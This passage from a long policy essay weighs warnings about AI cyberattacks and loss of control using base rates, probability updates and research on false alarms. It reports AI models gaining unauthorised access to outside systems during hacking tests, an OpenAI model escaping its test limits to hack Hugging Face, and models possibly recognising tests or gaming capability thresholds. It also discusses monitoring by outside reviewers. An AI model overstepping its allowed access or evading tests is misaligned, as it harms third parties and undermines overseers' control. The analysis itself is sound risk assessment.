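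Spending on repairs also looked wiser than spending on finding more flaws. In *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, the security veteran interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) said that the real problem was fixing flaws. A bank that already knows of 500 flaws and has the staff to repair 20 a week gains little from a model that finds 500 more.

The choice between 4% and 0.8% affects only the government's decision about the rehearsals. The rehearsals are also the cheapest way to preserve the first of Martin's three conditions, that human safety doesn't depend entirely on computers. The expensive order fails the test by a factor of ten even at 4%, so ministers could reject it without settling the argument about Lawson's 35 years.

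Waiting would have been hard to defend for either the bank or the government. Anthropic and AISI both expected other models to have similar abilities soon. If that took six months and the bank's repairs took four, the bank had two months to spare. AISI had said that it would next test models against networks with active defences, so ministers could have promised in April to introduce the next, more expensive set of measures if a model succeeded.

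### What central banks and governments did

American officials acted first. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the big banks to an urgent meeting in Washington, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Within a week, Wall Street banks were testing Mythos on their own systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026).

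On 14 April the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, mentioned Mythos alongside the war in the Gulf. He said that regulators had to understand the model's implications quickly (Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026)). Policymakers at that week's spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had "far more questions than answers" (Bloomberg Law's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026)). At Bailey's request, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators around the world, on the weaknesses the model had found (CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026)).

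The European Central Bank reacted more calmly, raising the matter in its regular conversations with banks without calling an emergency meeting, according to Reuters' *ECB to warn banks about risks from Anthropic AI's new model* (2026). When it later told banks to tighten their security, it published no specific requirements. By then European officials had spent weeks in stalled talks with Anthropic about access to the model (The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*).

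In Britain, a group of regulators, financial firms and the National Cyber Security Centre met on 22 April. The Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance, which chair the group, announced afterwards that the industry "is prepared for these developments" (James (2026)). They did not name a test that an unprepared bank would have failed, so their announcement was as hard to check as Anthropic's. On 15 May the Treasury and the financial regulators told firms to repair flaws faster, review software that its makers no longer supported, and consider whether they had the right insurance. They added in a footnote to the FCA statement that they were not introducing new expectations.

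So the authorities mostly believed the warning, responded early and did little. They were right to hold off on the expensive measures. Their advice to firms was also sensible, since nearly all of it concerned work that pays for itself. But they set no deadline for that work and did not say what would trigger stronger measures, so a bank could put the work off until next year.

### The autumn

By June it was clear that Anthropic had not made up Mythos's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range three to thirteen). Most of the tests measured how well a model exploits known flaws, and Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding new ones. In May, serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 262% above the 2025 average, but Anthropic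 and others were suddenly paying for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false positives from Mythos.

In October, researchers using OpenAI's models reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. One of the flaws was 14 years old, and someone had noticed it in 2024 but did not think it important. The maintainers planned to publish the fix on 21 October, but word got out more than six hours early. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that Amazon had seen attackers using a flaw since 17 October. Sites that could not be fixed in time shut down or limited what visitors could do. The Internet Archive went offline, and its staff used an AI model to write fixes for their old versions of PHP.

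Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, compares the episode with the year 2000 problem, and it is just as hard to classify. He thinks the world was lucky that the early attacks didn't grow far larger. The flaw was clearly dangerous, though, because attackers were using it four days before the repair came out. The repairs probably prevented some harm, but nobody can say how much without knowing what happened to unrepaired sites.

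One episode can't show whether attacks were becoming more common. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) tries to count them, and by 17 November it had logged 289 published reports of attacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or probably did.

| Year | Reports | Reports in which AI did some of the attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | Not given |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
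| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The site's compilers warn that they count only incidents that people noticed and reported. They grade 146 of the 289 as confirmed, and only 57 have two or more independent publishers. Journalists and security firms were also looking much harder for AI in 2026 than in 2024, which would raise the total even if attackers had changed nothing. But extra attention should raise every kind of report by roughly the same factor. Reports in which AI did part of the attack rose sixfold in less than a year, while the others, such as frauds using cloned voices, rose from 67 to 98. Reporters may find attacks by AI more newsworthy, but otherwise the difference suggests that the attacks themselves have changed.

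### The same script again

Lawson wasn't persuaded that any of this amounted to the predicted disaster. In October the news site Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the day after a major catastrophe, which they expected within six to twelve months. The most likely was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) replied that cybersecurity had been following this script for thirty years. In the script, disaster is inevitable, the public panics, and only the aftermath will move Washington to act, unless fear of the scenario does so first. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence. The research organisation RAND used the same name in 1996 for an exercise, "The Day After... in Cyberspace II", in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States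 was at war with Iran, and Lawson judged that cyberattacks had been the least effective of Iran's responses.

Lawson accepts that planning for disasters is worthwhile, but he objects that companies use these exercises to tell Congress a story that suits them. That is a good reason to give the exercises a likelihood ratio of about 1, because companies would hold them whether or not a disaster was coming. Likewise, the familiar script isn't evidence against the danger, because people also recited it in the years when the conditions Martin describes held firm.

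Nine days later, Lawson criticized an article by Gary Marcus that combined several reports, along with deepfakes and disinformation, into a single AI storm. The reports said that American banks had noticed an alarming rise in AI agents accessing accounts, that Japan's government believed attackers there might have used Chinese models, and that hackers had attacked the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets. *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) points out that there was little sign of AI agents in the French case, and that experts thought the hackers had probably used traditional methods on devices that were needlessly exposed to the internet. Grouping such incidents together makes a threat look larger and harder to deal with. As a practical rule, officials can leave an incident out of the count until somebody has shown that AI had a part in it. This rule excludes the French hack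 and, for now, the Japanese attacks, since Japan's government only suspected that AI was involved.

Other sceptics disputed the most extreme version of the warning. In September Dario Amodei wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over "the entire internet" within six to twelve months. Martin answered that this was "not a credible warning", because Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, stay in place or escape the police (Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). As with grey goo, the objection was that the argument was missing a step.

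### Scoring the two claims

The claim about more attacks has probably come true, but the evidence is thin. The incident counts cover only published reports in which AI may have played a part, so they can't show that successful attacks of all kinds are 50% above the 2025 rate. Still, a sixfold rise in the reports where AI did some of the work is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If it is twice as likely, April's 50% probability rises to 67%, and an official could score the claim at about 0.7. People who gave it little credence in April because of the failed Pearl Harbor predictions were using the wrong reference class, since those predictions were about something else. The bank that paid for faster repairs and a team on duty at all hours made a good decision, and it would have been a good one even if the attacks had come a year later.

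Nothing close to the catastrophe had happened by 5 December. Those who discounted that claim heavily in April were justified, and so were ministers who kept essential services online. But the quiet months are very weak evidence about who had the better estimate. The official's 4% estimate implied a 96% chance of a year without a catastrophe, and the sceptic's 0.8% implied a 99.2% chance, so the outcome favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.03. The outcome also doesn't show that the rehearsals would have been a waste of money.

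Dismissing the model's abilities as marketing was reasonable for about a week. After AISI's results it was a mistake, and Epoch AI's June analysis made that clearer. The authorities made a smaller mistake by asking for the right work without setting a deadline. Whether a deadline would have sped up the work is unknown, and finding out would require comparing sectors that had one with sectors that didn't.

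It is also unclear what Anthropic achieved by keeping Mythos back. Its partners repaired some flaws before anyone could attack them, but researchers found the PHP flaws with OpenAI's models, so any head start lasted six months at most. The claim about catastrophe needs a new date, and two are already on record. The disaster the companies were rehearsing for in October should arrive by October 2027, and the takeover of the internet that Amodei warned of by September. If neither happens, an official should record both predictions as wrong. Until then, the most useful thing to watch is AISI's tests against defended networks, because a model that can beat competent defenders would be a much better reason to raise the 4% than another exercise about the aftermath of a disaster.

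## Worked example: warnings that people could lose control of AI

An official judging a warning about cyberattacks can start from decades of records. No comparable record exists for losing control of AI, so the official can follow the same steps, but the base rate will help much less. That makes it more important to find responses that make sense at very different probabilities.

The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham again needs to be restated as claims. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the Institute's director and research director, who told Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. That claim is about current research, and anyone could refute it by producing such a method. The fear behind it is about the future, and it can be stated as a near-term or a long-term prediction. The near-term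 prediction might be that by the end of 2028, an AI agent will keep running for a month while its developer tries to stop it. The long-term prediction is that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Most of the argument is about extinction, so the problem with base rates is worst there.

### Comparisons that give very different answers

A sceptic can start from the record of past technologies. People have adopted thousands of them, and none has wiped out humanity. If 1,000 of them count as similar to AI, Laplace's rule gives a prior of 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%, that AI will. If only 50 were powerful enough to compare with AI, the prior is 1 in 52, or about 2%.

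Sceptics also compare warnings about AI with earlier predictions of doom, all of which failed. Two hundred failed predictions would give a prior of 0.5%, but most of the people who made them were not experts on anything relevant. Scientists have seldom feared that a particular technology would end the world. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set off a runaway reaction in the air, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, critics feared that it would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. With grey goo, that makes three false alarms. Laplace's rule turns 0 out of 3 into 1 in 5, but that 20% comes entirely from the imaginary true case that the rule adds, so three cases are too few to give a useful estimate. In each of them, experts could also check the feared mechanism against well-understood science, which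 nobody can yet do for AI.

People who are worried about AI often start from biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, in the eight-week debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. After people reached the Americas and Australia, roughly three-quarters of the groups of large mammals there disappeared, though the changing climate may have killed some of them. But only 1% to 2% of all mammal species have died out since 1500, and rats and cattle have done well out of living with people.

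The biological comparison also applies only if AI becomes far more capable than people. Both groups see about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. Such AI would have a smaller advantage over people than people had over mammoths, so using 90% here favors the worried group's case.

| Reference class | Record | Prior for extinction |
|---|---|---|
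| Technologies in general (made-up count) | 0 of 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Predictions of the end of the world (made-up count) | 0 of 200 | 0.5% |
| Mammal species since 1500 | about 1.5% died out | 90% × 1.5%, or 1.4% |
| Scientists' fears about one technology | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| Large mammals that met people in the Americas and Australia | about 75% died out | 90% × 75%, or 68% |

The highest row can account for most of the estimate even for someone who mostly rejects it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that the large mammals are the right comparison, and otherwise uses the 0.1% for technologies in general. The combined prior is about 3.5%. If the official lowers that 5% chance to 0.5%, the combined prior is about 0.4%. Two people who both consider the comparison far-fetched can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of about eight.

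### Why nobody can count an extinction

A perfect record of survival is also less reassuring than it looks. Imagine 1,000 planets on which people invented three technologies, each with a 50% chance of killing everyone. About 125 planets would still have people on them, and every historian there would report that no technology had ever caused an extinction. Historians on planets where all three technologies were harmless would report exactly the same. (Philosophers disagree about whether being alive to write the history is itself a sign of living on a safer planet.)

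When physicists assessed whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth, they pointed out that cosmic rays, natural particles from space, had been hitting it at higher energies than colliders produce for billions of years without destroying it. But if cosmic rays had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice. Physicists therefore also looked at the Moon and at very dense stars, which are hit by the same particles and whose destruction we would have been around to see.

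Technological disasters short of extinction are some evidence about the risk of extinction, because they leave survivors to count them. If inventions often came close to killing everyone, some should have killed a tenth of humanity. None has, which is real evidence against dangers that cause harm at every scale, but much weaker evidence against a danger that would cause no smaller disasters first. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), written to rebut sceptics, lists the argument that no such catastrophe has happened yet among the sceptics' mistakes. That is too harsh, because the argument has some force.

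The argument that earlier warnings proved false loses force if the hazard is growing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander imagines a patient who takes 100 mg of an untested drug against a doctor's advice, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. The patient is fine each time and trusts the doctor less, but then dies after taking 1,000 mg. Suppose the first generation of an AI model had a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe and that the chance doubled with each generation. There would be a 90% chance of getting through the first ten generations without a catastrophe, and the eleventh would carry a 10% risk. Alexander adds that this reply works only where there is a reason to expect the danger to rise. Someone who predicts at every election that the winners will abolish democracy should lose credibility each time it doesn't happen.

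### The estimates from 2022

Reference classes can't settle the matter, so people have turned to forecasters. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The disagreement within each group was larger than the disagreement between the groups. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, so at least a quarter of them gave a lower estimate than the median superforecaster.

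Some of the gap may reflect who took part. About 42% of the tournament's experts on all subjects had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. Readers raised both points in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Experts without a particular interest in existential risk may have been the most likely to leave.

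Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When researchers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. An employee of the Institute thought that practised forecasters would be less affected. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change the answer by a factor of a thousand.

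### Can numbers like these guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' estimates of the risk from AI are guesses, because there is neither a reference class of similar past events nor a theory to extrapolate from. They point out that scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids without ever having seen a catastrophic impact, because they know how often small asteroids hit and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones.

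A good track record is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first one ahead. So a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could have an excellent record for a lifetime. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a probability that nobody can justify to those who would lose out.

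Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities are useful even for rare and unique events. She worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she had an interest in the answer. One of her reasons is that people who give numbers about AI progress can build up a record and be held accountable for it. That applies to questions that events will settle within a few years, but not to an estimate for 2100.

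Aryeh Englander, who read the essay on the blog then called AI Snake Oil, raised a better objection. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Englander asked how they could be confident about what raises that risk if nobody can estimate it. Uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them.

Even if officials refuse to state a probability, a government that turns down a precaution is acting, by the cost–loss rule, as if the probability were below C/L. A more practical problem is that forecasts of extinction already include a guess about what people will do to prevent it. If a forecaster says 0.4% because they expect governments to act in time, a minister can't use that figure as a reason not to act.

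Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one should treat 0.38% or 3% as a measurement. They advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. An official can test directly whether a policy meets those criteria.

### What sceptics and worried experts can agree on

In the eight-week debate, the sceptics' final estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Their definition also covered a permanent collapse, which would kill most people too. A 0.12% chance of losing 8 billion people is 9.6 million deaths on average, or about 125,000 a year until 2100, and a 20% chance is 1.6 billion. The sceptics knew that their number wasn't small in this sense. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

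Governments could spend the money on something else, so the table below converts each cost into lives, at the $5,000 a good malaria programme needs to save one. For delays to AI, the table assumes that advanced AI would prevent 1% of the world's 60 million deaths a year, so a year's delay would lead to 600,000 more deaths. All the costs and effects are made up.

| Measure | Cost in lives | Share of the risk it removes | Lives saved if extinction were otherwise certain | Worth it above |
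|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing and incident reports ($100 million) | 20,000 | 0.5% | 40 million | 0.05% |
| Research on keeping AI under control ($500 million) | 100,000 | 2% | 160 million | 0.06% |
| Holding the strongest new models back for a month of tests | 50,000 | 0.5% | 40 million | 0.13% |
| Halting development of stronger models for a year | 600,000 | 1% | 80 million | 0.75% |

The first two measures pass at both 0.12% and 20%, so the two groups can support them without settling their disagreement. The month of tests narrowly fails at the sceptics' estimate but passes at that of the median superforecaster in the tournament. The result for the halt depends heavily on the estimate used, since it fails at 0.12% and 0.38% but passes at 3% and 20%.

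The first two also pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Outside testers would find ordinary security holes, and customers want AI that does what they ask, so both would be useful even if there were no risk of extinction. But a cheap measure whose only benefit was preventing a catastrophe would fail the test if it were applied strictly. Englander suggested also asking whether a policy would help if the risk turned out to be high.

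The share of the risk removed is the least certain column. If a halt only postponed the danger by a year, it would be hard to justify at any of these estimates. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the risk, a halt does harm, and does more the higher the probability of extinction. People who disagree about a halt may therefore be disagreeing about whether it would work, in which case persuading them that the danger is real won't change their minds.

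### The incidents of 2026

The tournament and the debate took place before AI agents could do much on their own. By late 2026, there was evidence about how more autonomous agents behave.

Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers four times during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, when a mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records, but that search missed some records, and the company discovered the fourth case while collecting files for METR. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. These figures don't give a rate of misbehaviour, because in most of the 481 million records the model had no opportunity to do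 anything similar.

An incident at the AI Security Institute is harder to blame on a mistake, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed in ways that affected real people and organisations. In all these tests, at the Institute and elsewhere, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that released versions have.

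Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An agent that breaks rules to finish its task is very different from one that wants to escape. But the worry about loss of control doesn't require an AI to hate anyone, only that a capable system pursue its task in harmful ways and that people be unable to stop it. These incidents are small examples of the first condition.

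### What the outside reviewers concluded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. One limitation it listed was that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

In October, METR gave its assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and only to a lesser extent because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

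This reassurance weakens as models improve, because it depends on their being weak. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

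In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk from July's models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected of future models.

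SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can't police the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Its access also depends on Anthropic's goodwill. If those ties bias METR, its agreement that the risk is low is weaker evidence, and its criticisms are stronger evidence. But people who choose to work on AI dangers may be inclined to see them. In practice, an official can respond by adding a second team of reviewers with different funders and friends.

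Suppose that evidence like this had an 80% chance of appearing by now if AI is going to cause extinction this century, and a 40% chance if it isn't, since agents with internet access will sometimes do damage either way. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to 0.24%, the superforecasters' from 0.38% to 0.76% and the experts' from 3% to 5.8%. On the made-up costs above, the sceptics should now support a month of tests before release. The superforecasters' estimate is almost exactly at the threshold for a halt, so a small change to the guesses in the table could change their decision.

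### Calls for limits

Several company leaders have called for limits. In September Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

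These proposals are weak evidence of danger, because they have done the companies little harm so far and limits might slow their rivals. Disclosing the incidents hurt the companies more, because it gave regulators something to investigate.

The content of the proposals matters more than the motives behind them. A limit that takes effect only when a model reaches it is an if-then commitment, which sceptics can accept without giving up much. Its weakness is that a company about to reach the limit has every reason to find a way to score lower without building a weaker model, so outsiders would have to choose and run the tests.

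Burnham called for limits on the same day as Altman and Brockman. The Prime Minister's Office listed four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to accept. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. The first three largely match the measures that pass at both 0.12% and 20%, so other governments can accept them whatever they think about extinction. Like the White House accord, the guardrails leave open what happens if people can't step in or if the experts find a serious problem.

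### The demonstration that sceptics asked for

The sceptics in the eight-week debate would have been moved most by a test showing that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid being switched off. None of the 2026 incidents showed this. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic found the four hacking cases by searching old records, so nobody had been trying to stop the models at the time.

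A fair demonstration would have to meet conditions that both sides could agree on beforehand. The model would have the safeguards its customers get and an ordinary job to do, with no instruction to survive or spread. It would work in a sealed copy of a real network, so that nobody outside could be hurt. Partway through, trained staff would try to shut it down by the methods its developer would use. The test would count as a demonstration if copies of the model were still running two days later in, say, at least 3 of 30 attempts, and if a second team with no ties to the first got a similar result.

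A model's failure to survive would be weaker evidence than its success, because the model might have recognised the test and behaved differently. Testers could reduce that problem by trying many realistic jobs and checking whether the model behaves differently when the setting is more obviously artificial.

The median sceptic said that a successful demonstration would raise their estimate of the risk to 1%. In the table, a one-year halt becomes worthwhile at 0.75%, so on those figures the sceptics would join the worried experts in supporting a halt. A government could therefore write the test into law now as the trigger for a halt, while the two sides still disagree about whether any model will ever meet it.

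## Issuing a warning that a doubtful institution can use

People who believe a warning often fear that one false alarm will ruin their credibility and that nobody will listen when the danger arrives. Researchers have studied this cry-wolf effect mostly with weather warnings, because forecasters issue thousands of them and soon find out which were right.

### What false alarms do to listeners

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran some of the early experiments on false alarms, described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers they were about to receive an electric shock, called it off, and then warned them again. They showed less fear the second time. But someone waiting for a shock in a laboratory can't do much about it, so the experiments couldn't show whether false alarms also stop people from protecting themselves.

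Tornadoes provide a better test. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with a worse record of false alarms, other things being equal. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, roughly the gap between an average area and a fairly bad one, went with 12% to 29% more deaths. The difference is large, but casualty figures don't show who heard a warning or what they did about it.

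Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a severe storm. About 65% thought that 1 or 2 in 10 warnings in their area were false alarms, although the official rate was above half in most areas. Yet people in counties with higher official rates were less likely to take precautions. By these estimates, a household with a 50% chance of taking some precaution would have about a 45% chance in a county where the rate was ten percentage points higher. Perhaps people copy neighbours who have stopped taking shelter. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result, which was the first of its kind.

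Four later surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people had taken precautions. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, possibly because those who follow warnings closely also notice more false alarms. After a false alarm, respondents mostly expected to feel relieved and grateful, and 58% said they would be more likely to follow the next warning.

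What people did last month is stronger evidence than what they say they would do, which favours Trainor and colleagues' findings. About 30% of the respondents in the later surveys also lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, so there was less variation to learn from. False alarms probably reduce people's response modestly, though much may depend on what happens afterwards. *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Mackie's briefing note for people who issue warnings, advises them to explain why an alarm proved false, because people who understand the reason usually respond just as well the next time.

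### What a stated probability does

Forecasters can also reduce false alarms by warning only when they are more certain, but then they miss more storms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters did this, though their skill had not changed. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and short notice had about equally large effects on casualties, so swapping one for the other would not have saved lives.

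Another approach is to tell people the probability. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and a freezing night without salt cost $5,000, so by the cost–loss rule they should have salted whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. A computer advised them, and between 53% and 68% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms, depending on the group. Slightly reducing the false alarms did not significantly change how well the students followed the advice, but adding the chance of frost improved both their compliance and their decisions, though the gain was small, at around $50 a night.

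The players in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* faced a similar choice between a certain cost and a risk of a larger loss. After false alarms, players were less likely to follow a flat recommendation to act, because it had sounded certain. More players acted when they should have if they were given a probability, and giving them both the probability and the recommendation kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the advisers used probabilities helped little unless players also saw the probabilities.

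Forecasters who give probabilities can still lose trust after false alarms. *Weathering Climate Change* reports an experiment in which farmers used probabilistic forecasts. After false alarms, they trusted the forecasts less, did worse in later rounds, and said they would pay less for a real forecasting service.

A bare probability can also make a rare danger seem safe to ignore. In another version of the road-salting game, students decided whether to buy a special treatment for one night when extreme cold was possible but unlikely. In most groups the chance was high enough to justify it. Only 19% of students who saw the probability bought the treatment, compared with 55% of those who saw just an expected temperature. When the forecast instead showed how many times greater the odds were than on a typical winter night, 70% bought it. But this wording also persuaded 41% of the students who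 faced a 10% chance, when the treatment wasn't worth its price. Someone warning of a rare danger should therefore give both the probability and the comparison, for example "a 2% chance, which is ten times what it was last year".

### Dangers that are rare and disputed

Three differences probably each make a false alarm about AI more damaging than one about a tornado. A tornado forecaster is a trusted public servant, while someone who warns that AI could escape human control may work for a company that would profit from the attention. A tornado either arrives within the hour or doesn't, but officials may wait years to learn whether a warning about AI was right. Sheltering from a tornado takes little time, whereas precautions against AI could cost billions, and an official who spent a large budget on a false alarm could lose their job, as Sencer did after the swine flu programme. The size of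 the effect of false alarms in weather forecasting is therefore a poor guide to its size for AI. The finding that people are bad at judging a forecaster's record probably does apply to AI, because officials see far fewer outcomes for AI than householders do for tornadoes.

In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people judge witnesses in court cases. People found confident witnesses more credible than hesitant ones until they learned that a witness had made a mistake. The mistake then damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of it, and a hesitant witness who made the same mistake could end up seeming more credible.

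The risk of losing credibility discourages a warner from overstating only if somebody checks the claims. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, found that confident but inaccurate advisers got low ratings when people could see how accurate they had been. When that information was missing or costly, confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were accurate, and people made less effort to check their accuracy. The accuracy of long-range warnings about AI is similarly hard to check, which is another reason for officials to ask for claims they can check within a year or two.

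Admitting uncertainty reduces trust less than many experts fear. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave people figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of their uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. In a letter to a minister, "between 3% and 20%" is therefore better than "though this is highly uncertain".

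### Tests of AI messages

Campaigners have tested which warnings about AI work best on the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Of 18 messages on six themes, those about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst. The method only ranks messages against each other, so even a message ranked last could persuade people.

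Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. That may work on voters, but it is a poor approach to a doubtful institution. An official who checks the claims about jobs will find that the general alarm has so far been wrong or early, and may then discount everything else the campaigner says. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction would then have lost credibility over a warning they cared less about.

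Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in the summer of 2026, in which people recorded their reactions as they heard a script. The first script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the researchers replaced the company heads with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test limits and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and catastrophe now seemed plausible to them.

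The groups were small, and the researchers changed other parts of the script too, so the incident may not fully explain the change in reaction. Even so, the conservatives' first reaction was reasonable, since company heads can have commercial reasons to say such things. A documented break-in is better evidence than their statements, though it doesn't show that an agent could survive an attempt to switch it off. Several participants also thought of *Terminator* and other films, the kind of association that Lawson thinks distorts people's view of cyberattacks.

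Participants supported specific measures, such as mandatory incident reports and a way to switch a system off, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives liked these much better than "more regulation". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, responded to the same incident with a similarly specific request, sending OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

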